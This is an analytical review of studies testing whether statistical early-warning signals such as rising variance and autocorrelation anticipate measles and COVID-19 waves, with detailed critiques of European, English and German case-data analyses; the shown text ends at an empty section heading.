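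The current measles resurgence has not filled the gap. By late July 2026, 17 countries and territories in the Americas had reported 47,026 confirmed cases since it began, including 12,233 in Mexico, according to *Population-level measles RT–PCR cycle threshold values*. A standard test for the virus copies its genetic material until there is enough to detect, which takes fewer rounds when a sample contains more virus. The study looks for an earlier signal than case counts provide by examining how the typical number of rounds relates to the course of Mexico's outbreak.

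In Niger, too, recent work relies on simpler alarms. Elrha's *Validation of an alert system for responding to measles outbreaks* (2025) presents a system that combines a weekly and a three-weekly threshold for suspected cases. Elrha, a charity that supports humanitarian research, notes that existing alert systems are often too sensitive to be practical. Niger now also has a measles forecasting tool, according to Elrha's *Measles in Niger* (2026). Any test of critical slowing down there should use these methods as a baseline.

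The measles resurgence could be used for a direct test, because some states and provinces had large outbreaks and others had few cases. The main obstacle is that vaccination had kept measles eliminated for two decades, so most weekly counts in most places would have been zero. Researchers could pool places with similar vaccination histories, or use the sizes of the small clusters that followed imported cases, which should grow as R approaches 1.

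## COVID-19 second waves in Europe, where most indicators fell

Europe's second COVID-19 waves let researchers test the indicators on real case counts from many places at once, which nobody has yet done for measles. European countries brought R below 1 in spring 2020 and relaxed their controls towards the summer, and by autumn almost all had a second wave. If critical slowing down gives a usable warning, variance and autocorrelation should have risen as R climbed back towards 1. Dablander and colleagues checked this in 27 countries and found that the indicators mostly fell.

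### The stretch between the waves

The data were daily case reports to the World Health Organization from March to October 2020. They covered the United Kingdom and every European Union member except Spain, which Dablander and colleagues left out because its uneven weekend reporting caused problems for the program that estimated R.

For each country, the test period ran from the day R reached its lowest point after the first wave to the day R peaked after passing 1. The median period was 42 days.

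Ending the analysis at the peak should have made a rise easier to find, because the mean and the variance keep growing after R passes 1. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues called their choice of dates "biased in favor of detecting critical slowing down" in *Overlapping Time Scales Obscure Early Warning Signals of the Second COVID-19 Wave*, an August 2021 draft of the study. A significant rise in this test was also not necessarily an advance warning, since part of it could have come after R passed 1.

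Dablander and colleagues subtracted the average of the latest four days from each daily count, then computed the ten indicators used at Kericho over the latest 15 days. They compared each indicator's tau with the values from 500 null series generated from the ARMA model that best fitted that country's data.

### Results by country

The table gives the number of indicators, out of ten, that rose or fell significantly, with the longest stretches first.

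| Country | Days | Lowest R | Highest R | Rises | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 110 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyprus | 98 | 0.72 | 1.42 | 1 | 2 |
| Italy | 87 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 1 | 2 |
| Austria | 77 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Luxembourg | 75 | 0.67 | 1.48 | 1 | 4 |
| Ireland | 61 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1 | 3 |
| Belgium | 59 | 0.83 | 1.38 | 1 | 5 |
| Czechia | 59 | 0.79 | 1.38 | 0 | 3 |
| Greece | 54 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0 | 2 |
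| Finland | 54 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 52 | 0.77 | 1.22 | 1 | 6 |
| Slovakia | 50 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 1 | 5 |
| Slovenia | 48 | 0.63 | 1.48 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 43 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 3 | 1 |
| Estonia | 43 | 0.61 | 1.45 | 2 | 0 |
| Portugal | 40 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1 | 2 |
| Hungary | 35 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1 | 3 |
| Poland | 35 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0 | 2 |
| Latvia | 34 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 3 | 2 |
| Romania | 29 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 1 | 0 |
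| Sweden | 29 | 0.68 | 1.17 | 0 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 28 | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1 | 4 |
| Malta | 28 | 0.52 | 2.38 | 0 | 2 |
| Croatia | 27 | 0.38 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Lithuania | 26 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0 | 2 |
| Bulgaria | 25 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 14 | 0.66 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **22** | **61** |

Of the 270 tests, 187 found no significant trend. Twenty-two countries had at least one significant fall, and 16 had at least one significant rise. Rises outnumbered falls only in Latvia, the United Kingdom, Estonia and Romania. The mean, variance and autocorrelation were among the indicators that fell in many countries.

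If each of the 270 tests had a 5% chance of a false rise, chance alone would produce 13 or 14 rises. If the 5% covered false rises and false falls together, it would produce about seven. Dablander and colleagues, in a December 2021 draft, tested only for rises when they checked the effect of window length, which suggests that the higher figure is right. The 22 rises found exceed both figures, but the ten tests in each country share the same few weeks of data, so false rises tend to occur together. The excess over 13 or 14 is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond chance. The 61 falls are much harder to explain by chance.

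Not all the rises are evidence of slowing down, either. Dablander and colleagues reported that the indicators that rose in some countries were skewness and the first difference of the variance. The first difference can rise simply because the variance is falling more and more slowly, as it would when a first wave fades. If the variance drops from 100 to 50, then to 25 and 12.5, its first differences are −50, −25 and −12.5, which rise toward zero.

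The details also changed with the method. The August draft used a 25-day window for the indicators instead of 15 days, and its table shows 46 rises and 59 falls in total. Portugal had four rises and one fall in the draft, but one rise and two falls in the published version. Denmark, whose two weeks of data could not fill one window of either length, went from five significant trends in the draft to none in the published version. The coefficient of variation and the variance divided by the mean rose in several countries in the draft but fell in many in the published version. The falls in the mean, variance and autocorrelation appeared in both versions, so they are the more dependable part of the result. By contrast, O'Brien and Clements found warning signals most reliable before the second wave, according to the University of Bristol.

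### How the first wave hid the second

Dablander and colleagues attributed the falls in most indicators to the short time between the waves. When R drops below 1, the case count takes time to decline to the low level that imported cases can sustain. In their model of COVID-19, people incubate the virus for 5.2 days on average and are then infectious for ten. With those values, the excess of cases left by a first wave halves about every 18 days at R = 0.5 and about every 43 days at R = 0.77, the lowest value in Germany.

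European countries did not have that long. R almost always began to climb as soon as it reached its low point, while cases were still falling. The climb slowed the decline further, since at R = 0.9 the excess takes more than three months to halve. Recovery did slow as R approached 1, but what was slow to fade was the first wave itself, which was far larger than the small fluctuations the indicators are designed for.

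Variance and autocorrelation can both fall steeply while R stays constant. Suppose that R stays at 0.5 while a country's daily cases fall from 1,000 to 100, varying independently from day to day around that decline. An average of the latest four days lags behind the falling count, so it exceeds the current value by about 6%, or 59 cases when the count is 1,000. Dablander and colleagues computed the variance from the squares of such gaps. At 1,000 cases a day, the decline therefore contributes about 3,500 to the variance and random scatter contributes about 750. At 100 cases a day, the decline contributes 35 and the scatter 75, so the variance has dropped by 97%. Autocorrelation computed from the same gaps drops from 0.81 to 0.26, because the steady decline, which makes neighbouring gaps alike, now accounts for a smaller share of the variance.

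In *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016) studied the delay between R rising above 1 and the first major outbreak, which they called a bifurcation delay. Dablander and colleagues pointed out that a similar delay follows when R drops below 1, and that indicators computed during this delay track the decline and give no information about recovery from small disturbances.

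### Holding R down for longer

To test this explanation, Dablander and colleagues simulated two waves in a population of one million. R started at 3, with 10,000 people infected, and fell to 0.5 within 25 days. They held it there for a set time, then raised it steadily to 1. In matching runs without a second wave, R stayed at 0.5.

In simulations that held R at 0.5 for 200 days and then raised it over another 200, both the variance and the autocorrelation rose before the second wave and stayed flat in matching runs without one. The theory thus works in this model if cases have time to settle. In simulations that held R down for only 50 days, both indicators fell at first, whether or not a second wave followed. The variance later rose slightly before the second wave, but the autocorrelation did not.

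They then varied both the length of the lull and the time R took to return, over a range of 25 to 200 days, with 500 runs for each combination. The study presents the AUC values as a colour chart, so the table describes them in words. The table's second column is derived from the halving time of 18 days.

| Days at R = 0.5 | First-wave excess left at the end | AUC of variance | AUC of lag-1 autocorrelation |
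|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05% | Among the two best, with the mean | Good |
| 100 | 2% | Still good | Weaker, like most indicators |
| 50 | 15% | Weaker | Below 0.5 if R returned to 1 in less than 75 days |
| 25 | 39% | Weaker still | Further below 0.5 after a fast return |

In the closest match to Europe, a lull of 25 days was followed by a return in less than 50 days. In this case, autocorrelation fell more steadily before a second wave than when there was no second wave, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

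The simulations are good evidence that a short lull is enough to spoil the indicators. They show less clearly how much of the damage came from the lull alone, because Dablander and colleagues set the span of the detrending average to about a tenth of the lull's length. The average covered 20 days after a 200-day lull but only three days after a 25-day one, and a shorter average removes more of the fluctuations.

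The explanation also fits the real data imperfectly. If more time helps, indicators should have risen more often in countries where R climbed slowly. But the five longest stretches, in Luxembourg, Austria, Italy, Cyprus and France, had three rises and 13 falls in 50 tests, a slightly lower share of rises than in the other countries. Latvia had three rises from just 34 days of data. This does not refute the explanation, because a long climb is not the same as a long lull, but time to settle does not account for the differences between countries.

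### Why the mean did well only in simulation

The plain mean had an excellent AUC in the simulations that most resembled Europe. In the real data, the mean fell in many countries and gave no useful warning. These findings are compatible because the simulations and the real data were used to answer different questions.

The AUC compares runs that have a second wave with runs that do not. After a short lull the mean falls in both, but it falls less when R is climbing. Suppose tau is −0.6 in every run with a second wave and −0.9 in every run without one. The AUC is then 1, even though the mean fell in every run. A health agency cannot make this comparison because it observes only one course of the epidemic and has no matching data in which R stayed at 0.5.

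An agency can compare its record with null series, as Dablander and colleagues did for the real countries. Those series have no trend on average, so their tau values centre on zero, and a record with a tau of −0.6 will never count as a significant rise. When Dablander and colleagues applied this test to their simulations, it detected almost none of the second waves in the realistic setting. The test's usual cut-off is badly calibrated for a record that begins in the middle of a decline. Treating a fall as the warning would not help, because the indicators also fall when no second wave is coming.

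A better null series would contain only the fading first wave. Producing one requires a model of how fast that wave should fade, but much of the indicators' appeal is that they work without a model. Dablander and colleagues cited earlier work in which comparing two fitted models, one with a threshold and one without, did better than testing an indicator against null series.

The mean had another disadvantage in the real data, because cases fall while R is below 1 and grow only once it is above 1. Whether the mean rises over the whole period depends on how far R was from 1, and for how long, in each phase. In Portugal, R went from 0.82 to only 1.07, which left little room for growth to offset the earlier decline. Changes in testing could also have distorted the counts. Dablander and colleagues allowed for reporting delays but otherwise took the reported numbers at face value, and acknowledged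 that such changes could have shifted the estimated date on which R passed 1.

### Whether other detrending could have rescued the signal

The choice of detrending method can reverse the direction of an indicator. In *The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination*, Gama Dessavre, Southall and colleagues (2019) simulated a disease nearing elimination in a model where the variance should rise. The variance gradually declined when they subtracted a moving average from a single record, but rose as expected when they subtracted the average of just four simulations of the same process. Southall and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in pertussis data from Mississippi. Every indicator seemed to rise when they detrended with data from other places, but the coefficient of variation was flat or fell slightly when they detrended by smoothing the state's own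 record.

Subtracting a four-day average is particularly damaging for COVID-19, because the fluctuations that matter last for weeks. In the import model, with an infectious period of ten days and a complete daily count of the people infected, this removes about 92% of the variance at R = 0.5 and 97% at R = 0.8. The full variance grows more than sixfold between those values of R, but the remaining variance grows only 2.6-fold, about as much as the mean. The autocorrelation of what remains rises only from 0.54 to 0.56, so even a slow, steady approach to the threshold would barely have changed the autocorrelation.

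A longer average keeps more of the slow fluctuations but lags further behind the decline. At R = 0.5, a 20-day average leaves 44% of the variance, compared with 8% for the shorter average, but it is 47% above the current count rather than 6%. Dablander and colleagues tried averages over 2 to 20 days and indicator windows of 5 to 30 days, and reported that the indicators did no better. That result would be expected if every span either removes the signal or lets the decline through.

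Laboratories and health offices often report fewer cases at weekends, and subtracting a moving average leaves that weekly swing in the data. The swing shrinks as cases fall, which lowers the variance further. Dablander and colleagues excluded Spain but did not correct the other countries' data for the weekly swing. Weekly totals would remove it, but they would reduce a 42-day stretch to six data points.

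Gama Dessavre and colleagues got results close to the theory by averaging over several similar places. They also got close when they simulated a population divided into four or nine parts and subtracted the average of the parts. A similar approach might have worked for regions within one European country if their first waves faded at the same pace. Otherwise, differences in timing between regions would look like fluctuations.

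No form of detrending could have made the stretches longer. Forty-two days is about four infectious periods, and telling R = 0.5 from R = 0.8 takes about 172, so most countries would have had far too little data even if the first wave had ended immediately. The study is strong evidence that the standard procedure fails between two close waves. It cannot determine whether a weak signal was present, and Dablander and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to diseases that approach the threshold slowly.

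They also questioned whether a warning that R is about to pass 1 is what a health agency needs. In several European countries, R hovered around 1 or fell back again, and no government can impose strict controls each time R passes 1. Cases also grow slowly when R is just above 1. In their model, cases take about 108 days to double at R = 1.1. When a disease has few cases, there is a further delay until an imported infection happens to start a large outbreak. Dibble and colleagues found that this delay is shorter when imports are more frequent and when R rises faster.

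Dablander and colleagues suggested that estimating R directly and forecasting when it will pass 1 may be about as easy as computing the indicators, and more reliable. Data on people's movements might improve the forecast further. The researchers tested neither approach, but any indicator for COVID-19 would have to do better than an estimate of R made from the same daily reports.

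## Other tests on COVID-19 waves, and why they disagree

Dablander and colleagues' findings for Europe conflict with those of several other COVID-19 studies. O'Brien and Clements flagged two-thirds of Europe's second waves, on average 27 days before cases took off. When the University of Bristol announced their study, it acknowledged "a lot of conflicting evidence" about early warning signals. Most of the conflict arises because researchers tried to anticipate different events and used different rules for what counted as a warning.

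### A combined score in 25 countries

O'Brien and Clements used daily case reports from January 2020 to June 2021 for the United Kingdom and 24 other countries. Each day, they computed the standard deviation, lag-1 autocorrelation and skewness of all the counts since the series began, put them on a common scale and added them up. They recorded a warning when this combined score stayed more than two standard deviations above its running average for two days in a row. When a wave ended, they discarded the earlier data and started a new series, beginning with a seven-day training period.

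In the UK, the combined score missed the first wave, which took off on 9 March 2020. It gave a warning 48 days before the second wave took off on 15 September, but its warning for the third came 10 days after that wave took off on 18 May 2021. The table gives averages across countries.

| Wave | Share missed, average of all indicators | Average timing of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 14.6 days before take-off |
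| Second | 0.27 | 13.2 days before take-off |
| Third | 0.22 | 5.0 days after take-off |

The low figure for third waves is misleading because late warnings did not count as misses. In Africa and the Middle East, for example, the combined score missed no third waves, but its warnings came half a day late on average. O'Brien and Clements wrote that second waves had the fewest misses, which they expected from theory because only in second waves did R rise through 1 from below. However, their figures show fewer misses for third waves, although second waves had the better record of advance warning.

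The combined score missed 28% of all waves, variance 37%, skewness 43% and autocorrelation 53%. Autocorrelation, the most direct measure of slow recovery, was the weakest of the three individual indicators. *Early warning signals predict emergence of COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021), a draft from June 2021, used return rate where the published score uses skewness. Return rate measures how quickly a disturbance fades, so the draft's score gave more weight to slow recovery.

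O'Brien and Clements did not report a false alarm rate, so it is impossible to know how much of the score's success came simply from giving warnings often. Any warning between the end of one wave and the start of the next counted as a success. In the UK, the second series began on 7 July 2020, and a warning could count on any of the 63 days after the training week. A warning on a randomly chosen one of those days would have come about a month early on average, so a 48-day lead is not by itself evidence that the score could anticipate the wave. Only nine of the other countries had a third wave by June 2021. Countries whose second wave had ended without a third following could have provided a real comparison.

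The score could also respond to plain growth in cases, because O'Brien and Clements did not detrend the data. Suppose a country averages 600 cases a day for 30 days, with a standard deviation of 30, and cases then grow by 2% a day for ten days. The standard deviation rises from 30 over the first 30 days to about 47 over all 40, although the scatter around the trend has not changed. R would already be above 1 during those ten days of growth.

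That may have happened in the UK, because the 48 days are counted to the take-off, not to the day R passed 1. At R = 1.1, cases in Dablander and colleagues' model would grow by only about 36% in 48 days, so the warning could have come after R passed 1 and still have been early by O'Brien and Clements' measure. An agency might welcome such a warning, but it would not be evidence of critical slowing down. O'Brien and Clements recommended the score as a sign of persistent growth in cases and a supplement to ordinary trend analysis. They also noted that the signals tended to be brief, which makes them harder to act on.

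### Ten places, grouped by how R behaved

Averaging over many countries could hide a real effect if the indicators work only when the theory's assumptions hold. *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) therefore selected ten places with second waves between March and mid-September 2020 and checked two assumptions in each, that R approaches 1 slowly and that the random fluctuations in cases roughly follow a bell curve.

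They put Austria, Luxembourg, Singapore, South Korea, the Italian region of Veneto and the Australian state of Victoria in the suitable group, and Denmark, Israel, Japan and Nepal in the other. They used active cases, an estimate of how many people were infected at the time, instead of daily reports. For most places, they calculated this by subtracting deaths and recoveries from total confirmed cases. Luxembourg's data were better because it was testing more than 70,000 people a week in a population of about 600,000.

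Proverbio and colleagues detrended the counts in two ways, with a seven-day smoothing curve and a statistical forecasting model fitted to each place. They computed the indicators over 14 days and measured their trends with Kendall's tau. To calculate the AUC, they compared trends in the period from 30 days before R passed 1 to five days after with earlier trends in the same place. The ranges in the table cover both detrending methods.

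| Indicator | AUC, suitable group | AUC, other group |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.67–0.71 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.52–0.53 | 0.28–0.50 |
| Skewness | 0.47–0.55 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.36–0.40 | 0.04–0.10 |

In the suitable group, variance was somewhat informative, while autocorrelation was close to guessing. In the other group, variance was a strong signal in the wrong direction. Proverbio and colleagues attributed this to delays or to the lingering effect of the first wave, and warned against treating a fall in variance as a usable sign. The average score for variance across both groups, weighted by number of places, is about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so the favourable result depends entirely on the grouping.

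A health agency could not have made that grouping in advance. Proverbio and colleagues measured how fast R rose by fitting a line from its lowest point to the day it passed 1, which requires knowing that day. They judged the fluctuations from the complete series, including data from after the transition. An agency could estimate both from the data available so far, but R might then start to rise faster. If the agency trusted its estimate of R enough to call the rise slow, it could also extend the fitted line to estimate when R would reach 1, without computing the variance.

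Some of the assignments were also borderline. Proverbio and colleagues put Victoria in the suitable group although its fluctuations were not close to a bell curve. South Korea and Japan had intermediate speeds, so the team separated them by their fluctuations. The team described Nepal's fluctuations as close to a bell curve in one passage and far from it in another. There were only ten places, so moving one or two between groups could change the scores noticeably.

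The comparison period may explain part of the very low scores in the other group. Israel's transition date was 1 June, so its comparison period ended around 2 May. If that period included some of the first wave's growth, the variance would have risen steeply during it, and almost any later trend would look weak by comparison.

The longest lead time was five days, in Luxembourg. Proverbio and colleagues dated the transition to the first day they could be almost certain that R was above 1. That day comes later than the day R most probably passed 1, so some or all of the five days may have come after R crossed the threshold. They acknowledged that they could not estimate lead times reliably and described the current achievement as "on-time detection".

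### Signals before the first wave

Critical slowing down should not occur before a first wave of COVID-19, because R was already well above 1 when the virus arrived. *Anticipating the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Pandemic* (Kaur, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless reported rising variance and autocorrelation in most of the nine countries it tested. O'Brien and Clements later summarised the result as both indicators rising in seven of the nine.

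Kaur and colleagues used cumulative confirmed cases up to the point where the curve turned sharply upwards. They subtracted a smoothed curve and compared each trend with those in 1,000 shuffled series. The table gives the probability that a shuffled series has a trend at least as strong. It leaves out India and Italy, where autocorrelation did not rise.

| Country | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
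|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| United States | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Spain | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| China | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Germany | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| South Korea | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Singapore | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The trend in variance had a p-value of 0.05 or less in four countries, and the trend in autocorrelation did in two. Only the United Kingdom met this cutoff for both, so the "seven of nine" figure includes many trends that could easily have arisen by chance.

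To explain the significant trends, Kaur and colleagues, who acknowledged that R was above 1 from the start, suggested that the outbreaks had been delayed. A simpler explanation is that variance rises as an epidemic grows. In the equations from Looker and colleagues' work on variance without a threshold, random events keep adding to the variance while existing disturbances grow or shrink. Early in an epidemic with R above 1, disturbances grow along with the cases. In the import model, the variance eventually quadruples each time cases double, even though the epidemic is not approaching a threshold.

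Cumulative counts make this worse because they can only go up. A count that grows 10% a day increases about 17-fold in 30 days. The gap between the count and a smoothed average grows in proportion, so its contribution to the variance increases about 300-fold. Shuffled series don't have this growth, so a test that compares the data with them is very easy to pass.

The results for India depended heavily on the end date. The signals were weak in about the first 40 days. When Kaur and colleagues extended the series to the national lockdown on 25 March, variance, autocorrelation, skewness and kurtosis all rose strongly, but daily cases were clearly rising by then. Smoothing also affected the results, since the variance trends in South Korea and Singapore reversed when the team used a much smoother curve.

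### Peaks in English local areas

R falls below 1 at the peak of a wave, when cases stop growing. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, asked whether the indicators could anticipate peaks as well as emergence and troughs. A reliable warning of a peak could help a government decide how long to keep restrictions in place.

Looker and colleagues began with 10,000 simulations of each of four situations, in a population of 100,000. The alarm usually came before the peak when transmission was constant or fell gradually. When a sudden lockdown cut transmission, the alarm came only afterwards. When transmission rose from a low level, only 15% of simulations gave an alarm before R reached 1, and they thought that even those alarms probably resulted from the small number of infections rather than from critical slowing down.

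That failure is probably due in large part to how quickly R rose. In these simulations, R stayed at about 0.5 for 30 days and then reached 1 in only about two weeks, while each infected person was infectious for ten days on average. Looker and colleagues did not settle why Brett and colleagues had been able to detect re-emergence in a similar model, but vaccine uptake in that model fell over 15 years, which gave case numbers far more time to respond to the change.

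Looker and colleagues used positive laboratory tests from June 2020 to December 2021 in 315 local authority areas in England. They added the daily counts into running seven-day totals, divided by population and subtracted the average for the surrounding health service region. They computed the variance over seven days and counted an alarm when it stayed more than two standard deviations above or below its running average for three days in a row. They restarted the average each time R crossed 1.

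The rule is sensitive to sudden changes. A variance that rose in a straight line from the start of the series would stay about 1.7 standard deviations above its running average and never cause an alarm, but one that accelerated or jumped after a quiet stretch would trigger it. The three-day requirement is weaker than it looks because consecutive seven-day totals share six days.

Of the 315 areas, 271 (86%) had an alarm before the peak around Christmas 2020. Most of the 44 misses were in areas with flat peaks or where R hovered around 1. In March 2021, no local area or region seems to have had an alarm before R crossed 1 near the return to low case numbers. Autocorrelation was too noisy to use in any of the areas.

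Looker and colleagues did better with spatial variance, which measures how much the areas within a region differ from one another on a given day. They tested it on three peaks in each of England's seven health service regions, in November 2020, January 2021 and July 2021. Spatial variance gave an alarm before all 21 peaks, compared with 18 for the variance of new hospital admissions and 17 for the variance of hospital occupancy. Before the January 2021 peak, it gave 23 days' warning in the East of England but only four in the Midlands.

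These hit rates are high, but Looker and colleagues did not measure how often alarms sounded when no transition followed. Every local area had a Christmas peak, so there was no comparison group. They counted alarms from the end of October onwards as warnings of the peak and attributed earlier ones to the take-off before it, so almost any autumn alarm could count as a warning of one or the other. They acknowledged that an alarm does not indicate when a transition will come or what kind it will be.

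The regional order of the alarms suggests that many of them were responding to growth. They came first in the east and south-east and last towards the north-west, which matches the spread of the more contagious Alpha variant. Cases in an area where Alpha arrived early would have risen above the regional average, raising both the local and the spatial variance. England also entered a national lockdown in early January 2021, and in the simulations no alarm came before a sudden lockdown. Detecting Alpha's spread early would have been valuable, but that is different from predicting when the wave would peak.

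### A spatial indicator in Germany

As an epidemic approaches its threshold, chains of infection get longer and should link cases over greater distances. *Early-warning indicators of spatial epidemics from gauge-mediated contagion* (Bernal-Alvarado and Delepine, 2026) tested this on COVID-19 reports from 400 German districts between 2020 and 2023. It measured how quickly the correlation between districts' case counts faded with distance in 21-day windows. A slower fade should mean that a wave is coming.

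The spatial indicator led the rise in cases in 350 districts (87.5%), by a median of three days. Bernal-Alvarado and Delepine also tried the growth rate of each district's own cases, converted into a rough estimate of R. This estimate led in all 400 districts, by a median of two days. Where both led, the spatial indicator was typically one day earlier. A growth rate leads the case count because growth is fastest before a wave peaks. A one-day advantage over such a simple measure is small, especially since the spatial indicator gave no lead in 50 districts.

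They obtained a much longer lead for Germany as a whole by comparing two estimates of R, one from a standard model and one from their own model, in which past infections continue to affect transmission for a while. Their estimate passed 1 first in 17 of 19 paired waves, by a median of 31 days, but this is a lead over the standard estimate of R, not over a wave of cases. The result also depends heavily on how they paired the onsets, because their model produced 22 in about four years, or roughly one every two months. They chose how long past infections affect transmission by fitting the model to the whole period, which an agency could not have done at the time.

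Other recent work relies less on the fluctuations. For instance, Agosto, Cerchiello and colleagues (2026) argue in *The role of vaccination roll-out in the monitoring of Covid-19 pandemic spread* that reliable outside data can help detect new surges.

### The United Kingdom, Luxembourg and Austria compared

Many countries appear in more than one of these studies. The results for the United Kingdom, Luxembourg and Austria help show where the studies' conclusions differ.

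| Place | Tested by | Target event | Data and detrending | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Kaur and colleagues | Sharp rise of the first wave | Cumulative cases, smoothed curve subtracted | Shuffled series | Variance and autocorrelation rose |
| United Kingdom | O'Brien and Clements | Take-off of three waves | Daily cases, no detrending | Running average | First missed, second 48 days early, third 10 days late |
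| United Kingdom | Dablander and colleagues | R passing 1 before the second wave | Daily cases, four-day average subtracted | Generated null series | Three of ten indicators rose, one fell |
| England | Looker and colleagues | Christmas 2020 peak | Seven-day totals, regional average subtracted | Running average | Alarm in 271 of 315 areas |
| Luxembourg | Proverbio and colleagues | R passing 1 | Active cases, two methods | Earlier trends in the same place | Variance rose, five-day lead |
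| Luxembourg | Dablander and colleagues | R passing 1 | Daily cases, four-day average subtracted | Generated null series | One indicator rose, four fell |
| Austria | Proverbio and colleagues | R passing 1 | Active cases, two methods | Earlier trends in the same place | Variance rose slightly |
| Austria | Dablander and colleagues | R passing 1 | Daily cases, four-day average subtracted | Generated null series | None rose, three fell |

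Kaur and colleagues found their clearest signal in the UK's first wave, where O'Brien and Clements found none. Both were trying to anticipate rapid growth in cases, so the target event does not explain the difference, but the data and the rule for detecting a signal probably do. A cumulative count keeps climbing even when daily cases are flat, and a steady climb is enough to produce a high tau. O'Brien and Clements counted a signal only when their score jumped well above its running average, which is unlikely when there are only a few cases a day.

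The two studies disagree mainly about Europe as a whole, and less about the UK's second wave. Dablander and colleagues also found more rises than falls in the UK, one of only four countries where they did. The difference in starting dates is probably the biggest reason for the disagreement. O'Brien and Clements restarted their series once the first wave had subsided, while Dablander and colleagues started when R was at its lowest and cases were still falling. O'Brien and Clements also required only two consecutive days above the alarm level, whereas Dablander and colleagues looked for a steady rise over the whole period.

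The kind of window can also affect the results. In an early version of their work on classifiers, Gao and colleagues reported AUCs on simulated data from 0.99 with long expanding windows down to 0.7 with short rolling ones. O'Brien and Clements used an expanding window and Dablander and colleagues used a rolling one, so their results could differ even on identical data.

The results for Luxembourg and Austria conflict most sharply, because both teams wanted a warning of the same event. Their windows were almost the same length, 14 and 15 days, so window length is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Detrending does not seem to be the main cause either. Proverbio and colleagues detrended the Luxembourg data with two methods, and although the remaining fluctuations had a correlation of only 0.23, their variance rose before the transition with both. The type of data may have contributed, since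 active cases change more smoothly than daily reports, but Proverbio and colleagues found broadly consistent results when they repeated their analysis with daily reports.

The remaining differences between the studies are the period they analysed and the comparison they made. Dablander and colleagues measured one trend over 75 days in Luxembourg and 77 in Austria, starting while the first wave was still fading. Proverbio and colleagues focused on the last 30 days before the transition and the first five after it.

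Both could be right. Suppose the variance falls steadily from 100 to 10 over 45 days as the first wave fades, then rises to 20 over the next 30 days as R approaches 1. Over the last 30 days, tau is 1, its maximum. Over all 75 days, it is −0.62, which indicates a clear fall. The same variance would therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other.

An agency could look only at recent weeks, as Proverbio and colleagues did, but it would not know when the last 30 days before a transition had begun. It would have to react to every upturn in the variance, including those not followed by a transition. Even with the better detrending method, the AUC in the suitable group was 0.71, which means that a randomly chosen earlier day had a stronger upward trend than a day near the transition about 29% of the time.

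## How often the signals appeared and how often they misled

Any tally of successes depends on the counting rules, because the same variance can count as a success in one study and a failure in another. The best-known tally is the 2023 review by Delecroix and colleagues. They searched for studies that cited either of two leading papers on critical slowing down, added a keyword search of three databases, and narrowed 60 candidates to 37 studies published between 2013 and 2022. They concluded that 36 of the 37 detected significant signs of slowing down before an outbreak began or ended. Sensitivity ranged from 0.03 to 1, and lead times ranged from 10 days to 68 months.

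### What counts as a success

The 36 successes can't be read as a 97% success rate, because 20 of the 37 studies used only simulated data (21 according to the review's abstract), and some sign of slowing down is almost guaranteed in standard transmission models.

A study could count as a success even when most of its results went the wrong way. The only outright failure the review describes is Ma's study of the first COVID-19 wave, which used a measure of disorder called Fisher information. Dablander and colleagues' study of Europe therefore seems to be among the 36, although significant falls outnumbered rises by 61 to 22. According to the review, it detected slowing down in 16 of 27 countries, but that is the number where at least one of ten indicators rose, which is a very low bar. Even a single worthless indicator, tested in 27 countries with a 5% chance of a false rise in each, would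 have a 75% chance of rising in at least one.

Two other entries fit the theory only loosely. In simulated outbreaks, Bury and colleagues got AUCs of 0.55 to 0.57 from the standard indicators, barely better than guessing. Michael and Madon studied lymphatic filariasis, a parasitic worm disease, during mass drug treatment and found that autocorrelation fell before elimination. In theory, it should rise as R falls towards 1 and fall only once R is below 1. The fall in autocorrelation may still be a useful sign that treatment is working, but it isn't evidence of critical slowing down.

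The range for sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because the review's abstract defines sensitivity as the share of outbreaks with a correct warning, but its main text calls the same range "performance", a term it mostly uses for the AUC. A value of 0.03 would mean that an indicator missed 97% of outbreaks if it is a sensitivity, but that the indicator nearly always moved in the wrong direction if it is an AUC.

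The lead times have similar problems. The main text includes leads of zero and three days, although the abstract gives a minimum of 10 days. The longest lead the main text attributes to a particular study is four years, for mumps, and it gives no source for the 68 months. The nearest match in the malaria study is a brief signal 65 months before the Kericho outbreak, but the review gives Kericho's lead as 6 to 24 months.

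Delecroix and colleagues acknowledged that few studies reported false positive rates or lead times, and they expected publication bias to have inflated the results. If 20 teams each test a worthless indicator on one outbreak, on average one team will get a significant result by chance. If only that team publishes, the literature will show one success in one attempt.

The review recommends autocorrelation as the first choice of indicator because theory predicts that it will change in the same direction in every kind of data. But in the review's own results, variance was among the best indicators in 19 studies and autocorrelation in only 12. On real COVID-19 data, autocorrelation missed more waves than variance did in O'Brien and Clements' study, and it was too noisy to use in the local areas that Looker and colleagues studied.

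### 390 outbreaks of 31 diseases

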